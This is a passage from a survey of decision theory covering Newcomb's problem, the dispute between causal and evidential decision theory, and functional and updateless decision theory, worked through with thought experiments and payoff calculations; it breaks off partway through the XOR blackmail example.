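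| | She predicted black | She predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |
| Black, right hand | −$1 | $99 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| White, right hand | $99 | −$1 |

The agent is certain to get nothing if she points with her left hand, and she gets $49 on average if she points with her right. Yet pointing to the same box with her left hand would pay $1 more whatever the prediction was, so using her right hand is dominated. Spencer and Wells thought she should use her right hand anyway, and that the dominance principle is therefore false. Gallow cautiously agrees. He thinks dominance always provides a reason, but that other reasons outweigh it here, because an agent who uses her left hand is sure that the other box would have paid $100.

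### What stable advice costs

A causal theorist who allows exceptions to dominance can no longer defend two-boxing just by pointing out that it pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Gallow can still defend it, because in Newcomb's problem there is no stronger reason to give up the extra $1,000. But a one-boxer may ask why the prospect of $49 instead of nothing can justify a dominated act when the prospect of a million dollars cannot. In "Newcomb, Frustrated" (2024), Rhys Borchert and Spencer argue that solutions to problems of instability are generally hard to reconcile with two-boxing. Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares had already used unstable cases to argue for functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing.

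The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a related result from 2024, in which Gallow argues that a decision theory that removes instability must also reject the sure-thing principle. Stability and the principle can conflict in the case of the two boxes. If the agent knew the prediction, whether black or white, she would rather point to either box with her left hand than pay to point to it with her right. By the reasoning of Savage's businessman, she should have the same preference when she does not know the prediction. A theory that recommends using the right hand, so that she is not certain to choose the wrong box, has to reject this reasoning.

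EDT's advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act, but in the case of Fisher's smoking gene it departs from the businessman's reasoning, the sure-thing principle. Orthodox CDT keeps that principle, but its advice to the man in Damascus changes every time he starts to follow it.

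## Which theory leaves its followers better off, 1981–2024

Ahmed objected to the choice of the man in Damascus who won't pay for a coin partly because of its results. The oldest argument of this kind concerns Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers nearly always leave with more money than two-boxers. Each side has since found cases in which followers of the other side's theory predictably do worse, and the replies usually concern which people we should compare.

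### The taunt and Lewis's reply

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reports that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. We can set out the argument behind the taunt like this:

1. One-boxers win far more on average than two-boxers. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000.
2. The player knows this before she chooses, and she cares only about the money.
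3. It is irrational to choose an option if one knows that people who choose another option do better on average.
4. So it is irrational to take both boxes.

Two-boxers reject the third premise. Lewis says that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose; "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. He prefers the term "pre-rewards", because their choice does not cause the reward.

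Lewis would have liked one-boxers to accept this moral too, whatever they think rationality is. To see whether they must, he imagined that the predictor instead puts the million in the box only if he expects the player to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Suppose that choice is one-boxing. Taking one box is then excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the choice is two-boxing leads to the same contradiction. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so they don't tie.

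The new problem is therefore impossible. A predictor can make followers of EDT poor only by surprising them, whereas two-boxers knew what to expect. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently think it proves a great deal.

### Who faces the same choice

In 2018 Adam Bales also rejected the argument, arguing that it assumes what it is meant to prove. He imagined people with black or blonde hair who can each press one of two buttons, marked "black" and "blonde". The button that matches a person's hair pays $1,000,000 if it is black and $100 if it is blonde, and the other button pays nothing. If the two groups are the same size and 99% of each press the matching button, people who press "black" average $990,000 and people who press "blonde" average $99. A blonde woman who knows these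 averages should still press "blonde", because pressing "black" would pay her nothing.

Bales argues that a comparison of winnings is fair only if people's circumstances are the same, apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Pressing a button makes no difference to anyone's hair, but it is harder to settle neutrally whether taking one box makes a difference to the million. A causal theorist says that it doesn't, while a one-boxer may say that it does in the sense that matters, because it is evidence that the million is there. The argument therefore refutes CDT only if we have already rejected CDT's account of what a choice makes a difference to.

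Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both:

| | Full box | Empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers got more on average, but two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. In a blog post that shares Lewis's title, *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz describes the dispute as being about when two people face the same choice. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose, which puts all 2,000 players together. Schwarz groups them by the facts outside their control, so someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 does not face the same choice as someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. Schwarz admits he can't justify his grouping without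 begging the question, and thinks Ahmed can't either.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to keep some connection between rationality and money, through a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe eventually decides that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, rather than how much they have. Two-boxers do better by this measure because they always leave with $1,000 more than they would have got from the opaque box alone, although they remain much poorer than one-boxers. Erica could fairly ask why she should care about creating wealth if she only wants to have it.

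In 2016, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the standoff with a different case. Houdini, a perfect predictor, decides what to put in crates A, B and C according to which one he expects the agent to take. Everyone who takes A gets $1,000,000, and everyone who takes C finds all three crates empty. But B holds more than A if he predicted A, and the same amount otherwise, so a causal theorist will not take A. Once she is sure she won't take A, she is also sure that he did not predict it. C then looks at least as good as B, because it holds more than B if he predicted B and the same amount if he predicted C, so she takes C and gets nothing.

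In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that they got $1,000 more than they would have by taking one box. People who take crate C can't say anything similar, since any other crate would have given them the same amount. Hare and Hedden concluded that this case was not a stalemate. Bales replied that taking C is still not a mistake on the causal comparison, because the people who took it could not have done better. To criticise them, we would have to compare them with people who had full crates, and causal theorists object to that kind of comparison in the original argument.

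### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, answers the taunt with a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Mary bets on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game she must take one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

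On average, a bet on the Yankees gains 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox loses $0.70. But just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win. If he says she will win, *V* is $1 for betting on the Yankees and $2 for betting on the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, *V* is −$2 for the Yankees and −$1 for the Red Sox. If she follows EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. A causal theorist who takes the states to be a Yankees win and a Red Sox win, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, bets on the Yankees every time.

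Over 100 games, the two of them would do as follows:

| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Red Sox (EDT) | 10 games, +$20 | 90 games, −$90 | −$70 |
| Always bets on the Yankees (CDT) | 90 games, +$90 | 10 games, −$20 | +$70 |

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (2011), Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius has averaged over the wrong population. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks we should ask what an agent can foresee given her evidence when she chooses. When Mary bets, she knows what the predictor has said. Among people told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox average $2 and those who bet on the Yankees average $1. Among people told they will lose, the Red Sox are again the better bet by $1. The causal theorist is richer overall only because she is told more often that she will win.

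This is very close to what two-boxers say about one-boxers. The two sides have swapped arguments, and EDT's defenders now insist that we compare only people in the same position. They can say that they are consistent, because they group people by their evidence in both cases. But Schwarz points out that judging a theory by its expected payoff given the agent's evidence is already judging it by EDT. Causal theorists can give their own reason for comparing the totals. Mary's bet doesn't influence who wins the game, but it helps determine whether she wins her bet, and so what the predictor told her.

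Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. There is certainly some tension between Mary's beliefs. She thinks the Yankees win 90% of the time whichever way she bets, but when she hears that she is going to win her bet, she thinks the Red Sox are certain to win if she bets on them.

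Arntzenius's causal theorist is peculiar too, because Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that the bettor doesn't know he is a causal decision theorist and has no credences about which bet he will take. If he knew that he would bet on the Yankees and then heard that he would lose, he would become sure of a Red Sox win, and CDT would recommend switching. But if he then became sure that he would bet on the Red Sox, he would expect the Yankees to win, so he would be in much the same trouble as the man in Damascus.

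### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed constructed a case without a predictor. An agent is certain that the past state of the world determines what she does. She must take one of two bets on *P*, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

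If she takes Bet 2, the past must have caused her to, so *P* is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, *P* is false and she loses $1. *V* is therefore −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. But *P* is about the past, which she can't influence. If *p* is her credence in *P*, then

$$U(\text{Bet 1}) = 10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$$

$$U(\text{Bet 2}) = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$$

Bet 1 is dominant and its *U* is $9 higher for every *p*, so CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Ahmed concluded that CDT "stands refuted".

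A causal theorist could repeat Lewis's reply and say that someone who takes Bet 1 and loses $1 would have lost $10 if she had taken Bet 2 with the same past. But if determinism is true, the laws of nature don't allow anyone with her past to take Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, a few two-boxers find a full box, so we can compare them with one-boxers who also had one. In Ahmed's case, everyone with the same past makes the same bet, so we can't compare people who took Bet 1 with people who had the same past and took Bet 2.

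Lewis's account of conditionals lets us imagine such people by holding the past fixed and supposing a small violation of the laws. This causes trouble with bets on the laws themselves, as McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, using another of Ahmed's cases. An agent is almost certain that some deterministic theory is true. She can bet on it or against it, and she gets $1 if her bet is right. Suppose that the theory is true, and that she bets on it and wins. On Lewis's account, if she had bet against it, a violation of its laws would have made it false, so she would have won that bet too. According to CDT, betting against the theory is therefore at least as good as betting on it, even though she is almost certain that it is true.

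### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of conditionals can solve both problems. He considers two problems in which the agent can raise her hand or keep it down. In both, she thinks that *D*, a particular set of deterministic laws, is more likely than not to be true.

In the first problem, raising her hand endorses *D* and keeping it down denies *D*, and she only wants to be right. It seems obvious that she should raise it. In the second, she gets a large prize if *H* is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. *H* says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with the laws in *D*, entails that she raises her hand. This is Newcomb's problem with the world of 1900 in place of the predictor, so a causal theorist should tell her to keep her hand down, however small the bonus.

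As before, let *P*(*X* ‖ *A*) be the probability of *X* on the supposition that she does *A*. Any theory that gives the causal theorist's answer to the second problem is committed to

$$P(\neg D \parallel \text{down}) \ge P(H \parallel \text{down}) \ge P(H \parallel \text{up}) \ge P(D \parallel \text{up})$$

The first inequality holds because if her hand is down and *H* is true, the laws in *D* have failed. The middle inequality holds because otherwise a large enough prize would make it worth giving up a small enough bonus. The last holds because if her hand is up and *D* is true, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to her raising it, so *H* is true. The chain starts with her chance of being right in the first problem if she denies *D* and ends with her chance if she endorses it. Denying *D* is therefore at least as good as endorsing it, which contradicts the obvious answer.

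The proof applies to any theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging, including the usual versions of CDT. It also applies to EDT, which escapes by having the agent raise her hand in both problems. The underlying difficulty, as Schwarz puts it in *Decision-making under determinism*, is that we can't hold both the past and the laws fixed while we vary the choice. Elga shows that nobody who thinks *D* more likely than not can treat both *D* and *H* as independent of what she does. If she could, then supposing that her hand is up would show that *P*(*D*) is at most *P*(*H*), and supposing that it is down would show that *P*(*D*) is at most 1 − *P*(*H*), so *P*(*D*) could be at most 1/2.

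### Amendments and defences

Some causal theorists respond by letting the past vary. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that in a deterministic world the past would have been slightly different if we had acted differently. As Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a version of CDT that uses such conditionals gives the answers that Ahmed wants. Ahmed objects that this kind of dependence on the present isn't causal. Another drawback is that, on this version, the agent in Elga's second problem should raise her hand, but this may not matter much because it is so odd to care about the state of the world in 1900. Bales has expressed sympathy for letting the laws vary instead. If laws are only summaries of what happens, perhaps our choices influence what the laws are.

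Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson, whose proposal Elga describes, remove from the decision table any combination of act and dependency hypothesis that the laws rule out. In Betting on the Past, this leaves a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so the agent should take Bet 2. Their *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* ties the truth of certain conditionals to facts about the actual world so that a causal theorist can bet sensibly on the laws.

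Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, and he wants a theory that gets them all right. Roughly, as Elga describes it, the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth she can't influence. Bet 1 is compatible with the past only if *P* is false, so on this assumption it loses $1, while Bet 2 wins $1. Such proposals need careful formulation because, if determinism is true, any act the agent doesn't perform is incompatible with the past and the laws taken together. This is true of taking one or two boxes as well as of Ahmed's bets.

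James Joyce defended CDT in 2016 by denying that dominance reasoning applies to Betting on the Past. He argued that the problem has no suitable set of states, because the candidates are not independent of the agent's acts. Causal theorists say something similar about a player who divides Newcomb's problem into right and wrong predictions. Some philosophers also say that an agent in such a case can't see herself as free, so she isn't making a decision. McNamara disagrees, and wants a version of CDT that gives the agent good advice.

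He keeps Stalnaker's formula and argues that causal theorists have paid too little attention to context, which affects, for example, whether people hear a conditional as backtracking. He thinks a theory that takes context into account can give the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases. Elga had briefly suggested exploring this approach. Melissa Fusco offers a related defence, in which she rejects Elga's assumption that the agent uses the same suppositional probabilities in both of his problems.

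These replies all give up something that made CDT attractive. The two-boxer's argument seemed simple because nobody can change the past. Anyone who allows exceptions under determinism has to explain why they don't also apply to Newcomb's problem, where the player may also believe that the past has determined her choice.

### Selling boxes to causal theorists

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has already predicted what he will do, with 75% accuracy, and has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The case requires neither determinism nor a perfect predictor.

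Since the seller never expects him to buy both boxes, at least one of them contains $3. His credences *p*₁ and *p*₂ that box 1 and box 2 contain the money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50 and a price of $1, so under CDT he should buy. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left it empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his $1, a loss of $0.25, so under EDT he should buy neither box.

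Deliberating until his credences settle, as Arntzenius and Joyce recommend in other unstable cases, doesn't prevent the buyer's loss. His preference between the boxes may change as he deliberates, but at every stage he values at least one of them at $1.50 or more. Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would help, because he would then get the $3 at least half the time. The case assumes that he can't do this, and a seller worried about coins could leave both boxes empty whenever she expected him to toss one.

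A causal theorist can still question the comparison. Suppose that 500 people buy box 1 and 500 buy box 2, and that the seller predicted each person would buy one of the boxes. In each group, 375 people find nothing and 125 find $3, so together the 1,000 people lose $250. But box 1 contains $3 for 500 of them: the 125 who bought it and found the money, and the 375 who bought an empty box 2. If all 1,000 had bought box 1, with the contents unchanged, they would have gained an average of $0.50. CDT uses this hypothetical average, while EDT uses what people who buy a box actually receive.

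Lewis's reply is harder to make here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have got more than $1,000. Someone who pays for an empty box could have kept her dollar or made $2 by buying the other box, so she can't say she had no better option. But people who buy nothing, though they keep their dollar, have usually turned down two full boxes. A causal theorist can say that they wasted a better opportunity than the buyers ever had.

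In the second version, which Schwarz sets out in *More troublesome sequential choices*, the buyer can first pay $0.20 to avoid seeing the boxes. He knows that if he sees them he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have kept it and bought nothing. A causal theorist may answer, as in other arguments about sequences of choices, that each of the buyer's decisions was rational when he made it. But we must then accept that a rational person will pay to avoid a harmless offer.

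Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* makes a similar point with larger sums. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other nothing. The agent can take either box now, or take $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already shown which box she will end up taking. Suppose the scan is perfect and the million is in the other box. She must think at least one of the boxes is 50% likely or more to contain the million, so taking that box now has a *U* of $500,000 or more. If she waits, she will still choose the empty box, so waiting has a *U* of only $1,000. Under CDT, she should turn down the $1,000 and take a box now, and she leaves with nothing.

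### Free information

Defenders of CDT have their own argument, based on the value of information. It seems that a rational agent should never pay to avoid free information, since she can always ignore it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT satisfies this principle.

Arntzenius uses a small version of Newcomb's problem to show that followers of EDT can foresee their own desires changing. The opaque box contains $10 or nothing, the other box contains $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. EDT's expected value, *V*, is $9 for taking one box and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2 for taking both. Mary, who follows EDT, types her choice into a computer but no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed. Before she sees what is in the boxes, she hopes that she typed "one box". But she knows that afterwards she will hope that she typed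 "both", because taking both is worth $1 rather than nothing if the opaque box is empty, and $11 rather than $10 if it is full.

For the same reason, she would rather not look before choosing. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. Looking therefore has a *V* of about $2, while taking one box without looking has a *V* of $9, so under EDT she should pay up to $7 not to look.

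CDT avoids this because plain credences behave differently from conditional ones. Let *U*ₑ(*A*) be the utility of *A* once the agent has learned *e*. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_A U_e(A) \;\ge\; \max_A \sum_e P(e)\,U_e(A) \;=\; \max_A U(A)$$

The left side is what she expects if she learns *e* before choosing, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses now. The inequality holds because she can then choose the best act for each thing she might learn. The equality holds if her credences in the dependency hypotheses will on average be what they are now, and if the information doesn't change what each act would lead to under a given hypothesis. For *V* the equality can fail. If Mary thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5, so she expects the *V* of one-boxing to average $5 after she looks, although it is $9 now.

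A one-boxer can reply that people who look mostly leave with $1 and people who don't look mostly leave with $10. The inequality uses the same *P*(*e*) whether or not Mary looks, but Mary considers a full box less likely if she looks. So the principle that free information is never harmful also depends on whether we hold the contents of the box fixed. The one-boxer must still accept the strange consequence that Mary will pay to avoid learning something even though she already knows what she would do after learning it.

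Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because other theories, including functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box. Another argument for CDT starts from an act's actual value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of this value, which he takes to be the basic quantity that should guide action. An evidential theorist may accept the mathematics but deny that this is the right quantity to guide action.

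### When it is better to do nothing

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues for CDT without comparing agents' winnings. He considers ordinary situations in which the best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants, and claims that EDT makes such situations impossible.

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovering if she leaves her illness alone and a 50% chance if she takes a harmful drug. Doing nothing is best, and we would naturally say that it has no influence on her recovery, whereas the drug would interfere with it. But if she thinks she is equally likely to do either, her overall probability of recovery is 70%, and learning that she will do nothing raises it to 90%. If we measure influence by how an act changes the probability of an outcome, doing nothing promotes recovery. The overall probability is an average over her acts, so the act with the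 highest probability of recovery must be above the average unless all the acts give the same probability.

Supporters of EDT often deal with misleading correlations by accounting for a common cause, as the tickle defence does with the smoker's urge. Vassend argues that this method fails here because the illustration has no hidden common cause and its probabilities are correct.

Under EDT, the patient should still leave the drug alone, but Vassend thinks the difference matters because a theory of rational action should also explain why an act is best, and because people often decide by reasoning about influence without having precise probabilities. An evidential theorist may reply that her theory only covers how to use conditional probabilities, not how people arrive at them. Vassend thinks this reply would lose her the dispute with CDT, because if she may use any causal reasoning she likes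 to choose her probabilities, the two theories no longer differ.

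## Theories that evaluate the decision procedure, 2006–2026

Most causal theorists agree that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes his prediction, although they think it irrational to take one box afterwards. Since the 2000s, several writers have concluded from this odd combination that CDT asks the wrong question. They also reject EDT. On their theories, an agent should ask which policy or decision procedure would serve her best, and then act as it prescribes. (A policy is a rule that fixes what she does in each situation she might face.)

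### Commitments made in advance

Suppose a player learns on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. If she can bind herself on Monday to take only one box, her commitment will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, *U* is therefore $990,000 for binding herself to one box and $11,000 for binding herself to both. The AI researcher Yudkowsky points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that every decision theory approves of binding herself to one box. But if she reaches Wednesday without having bound herself, CDT recommends taking both boxes.

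Yudkowsky uses such commitments to answer Nozick's question to one-boxers about what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the smoker's, where dominance reasoning seems obviously right. A follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box, but she wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't change whether she has the lesion. Causal theorists can accept this distinction and still advise taking both boxes, because by Wednesday the player can't influence the prediction, just as the smoker can't influence her lesion.

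A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the drawback of this advice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't make her pay, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. For the hitchhiker, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

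Once she is in the city, paying would bring her no benefit, so under CDT she should keep her money. EDT agrees, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay. If the driver also wrongly disbelieves 1% of honest people, someone who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who would not pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

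In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, a billionaire will give you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money for the intention alone, and you may not use contracts or bets to force yourself to drink. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this now, it is hard to see how you can form the intention. Even if a disposition is well worth having, a person who accepts CDT may be unable to acquire it just by deciding to.

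The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it can also be rational to act on it. Causal theorists usually reject this inference. They can say that a hitchhiker in the desert should take a pill that would make her keep promises, even though it would later make her act irrationally in the city.

CDT even recommends partly giving up CDT. A player who follows it would want to become someone who takes one box from any predictor who examines her after the change, but both boxes from a predictor who examined her before it, since changing herself can't affect his prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that recommends against its own use is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. According to them, Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way.

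### From transparent boxes to functional decision theory

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that the player, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. A player who sees the million will get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Both CDT and EDT recommend doing so, and the predictor will therefore nearly always leave out the million for players who follow either theory.

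Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, since the million goes to people who would give up $1,000 once they had it. Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, because the money left in the box is easy to picture, while refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who has saved your life. A causal theorist could instead conclude from the same observation that our moral feelings about the driver mislead us.

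In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the online forum LessWrong. When an updateless agent observes something, she still uses her original credences to work out which policy has the highest expected utility. She then does what that policy prescribes for her observation. In the transparent-box problem, she therefore compares the policy of leaving the $1,000 if both boxes are full with the policy of taking it, as if she hadn't yet looked.

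Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 represents the agent's choice as the output of a computation. Anything else that runs the same computation, such as a copy or good simulation of her, must produce the same output. Yudkowsky presented the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. He also claimed that followers of CDT or EDT who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent in a large class of problems. Unlike Dai's agent, a timeless agent updates on what she observes, so the two agents can choose differently.

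Functional decision theory (FDT) grew out of both proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research organisation. It reached an academic journal in 2020, when Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises the rule as having a decision algorithm choose the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

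The rule resembles CDT's in its form. Let *δ*(*x*) be the output of the agent's decision procedure when she has observed *x*, and let *P* be her credences before the observation. FDT evaluates an act by

$$F(A) = \sum_w P(w \parallel \delta(x) = A)\,u(w)$$

To evaluate an act *A*, an agent using FDT supposes that her decision procedure outputs *A*, rather than supposing, as in CDT, that she performs *A*. She then changes everything in her picture of the world that depends on that output and holds the rest fixed.

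Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither influences the other, but if the sum had been different, both would have shown a different answer. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and if the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. In their view, a good prediction depends subjunctively on the procedure it predicts, but the lesion in the smoking lesion problem does not depend on the smoker's decision procedure. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would also have written something else if the sum had been different.

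FDT gives these values in four problems from earlier in the dispute, with the smoker's credence that she has the lesion written as *q*:

| Problem | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with 99% accuracy | one box: $990,000 | both boxes: $11,000 |
| Lewis's dilemma against an exact copy | leave the $1,000: $1,000,000 | take it: $1,000 |
| Death in Damascus, with an infallible Death and a $1,000 journey | stay: $0 | flee: −$1,000 |
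| Smoking lesion | smoke: 10 − 1,000*q* | abstain: −1,000*q* |

The agent therefore takes one box, cooperates with her copy, stays in Damascus and smokes. EDT gives the same answers in the first three cases. Under CDT, if survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man in Damascus, his deliberation can settle only when he is 50.05% likely to stay. He may well spend $1,000 to travel to Aleppo, where Death will be waiting.

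Only the last row separates FDT from EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on it. When they wrote out the smoker's problem in full, they had to assume that she doesn't know her own desires, much as Eells had objected. They now recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

Someone who follows FDT will be nearly certain that she is going to take one box and that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to switch to taking both, because to imagine doing so she has to imagine her procedure yielding "both boxes", which the predictor would have foreseen. A causal theorist would instead hold the contents of the box fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that each theory has its own dominance principle, which depends on what the theory holds fixed, so dominance can't settle which theory is right. If so, the million that the FDT agent imagines losing can't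 settle it either, because that loss also depends on what is held fixed.

### Acting against what one has seen

With transparent boxes, FDT goes further than EDT ever does. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the player would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Then

$$F(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

$$F(\text{both boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

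So she leaves the $1,000 behind, because her calculation still includes the case where the box is empty, even though she can see the million in it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she would have committed to this choice in advance, and that acting as if one had made the best commitment takes fewer resources than making it. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold here, just as Arntzenius's Mary would pay not to look.

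Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, asks for a greater sacrifice. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the $100. CodeSOTA's *Counterfactual Mugging* works out what a policy of paying is worth in advance:

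$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. Before the toss, CDT and EDT would therefore both recommend a binding commitment to pay. After it, both recommend refusing, because you know the coin landed tails and paying can't gain you anything. Updateless theory and FDT recommend paying, because they still give heads a weight of one half. Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is right with probability *a* about both payers and refusers, paying is better when 5,000(2*a* − 1) is more than 50, that is, when *a* is above 0.505.

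The hitchhiker who pays owes her life to being someone who pays, but a person who hands the mugger $100 has gained nothing from her policy and never will, because the whole benefit belongs to an outcome that she knows did not occur. One might compare her to a homeowner whose house never burns down, except that the homeowner pays her insurance premium before she knows whether there will be a fire. Somebody could reasonably think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the person facing the mugger shouldn't, but the updateless argument applies equally to both.

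In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT recommend paying. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely worth blackmailing. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets refusers with probability *e*, refusing costs 1,000,000*e* dollars on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing whenever *e* is below 0.1%. A refuser who is blackmailed anyway loses $1,000,000 that she could have saved by paying $1,000.

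### XOR blackmail

In every case so far except the smoker's disputed problem, either CDT alone or both CDT and EDT disagree with FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with a case in which only EDT disagrees with FDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has the damage, or she will pay on receiving the letter. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

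If she pays, the house must be sound, because otherwise both conditions would hold and he would not have written. If she refuses, it must have the damage. *V* is therefore −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, and EDT recommends paying. Under CDT her payment has no effect on the termites. With credence *p* that they have damaged the house,

$$U(\text{pay}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,p - 1{,}000, \qquad U(\text{refuse}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

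and she should refuse whatever *p* is. To see what FDT recommends, suppose that one house in ten has the damage, and compare 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Damaged houses | Letters received | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | 100 | 900, all to sound houses | $100,900 |
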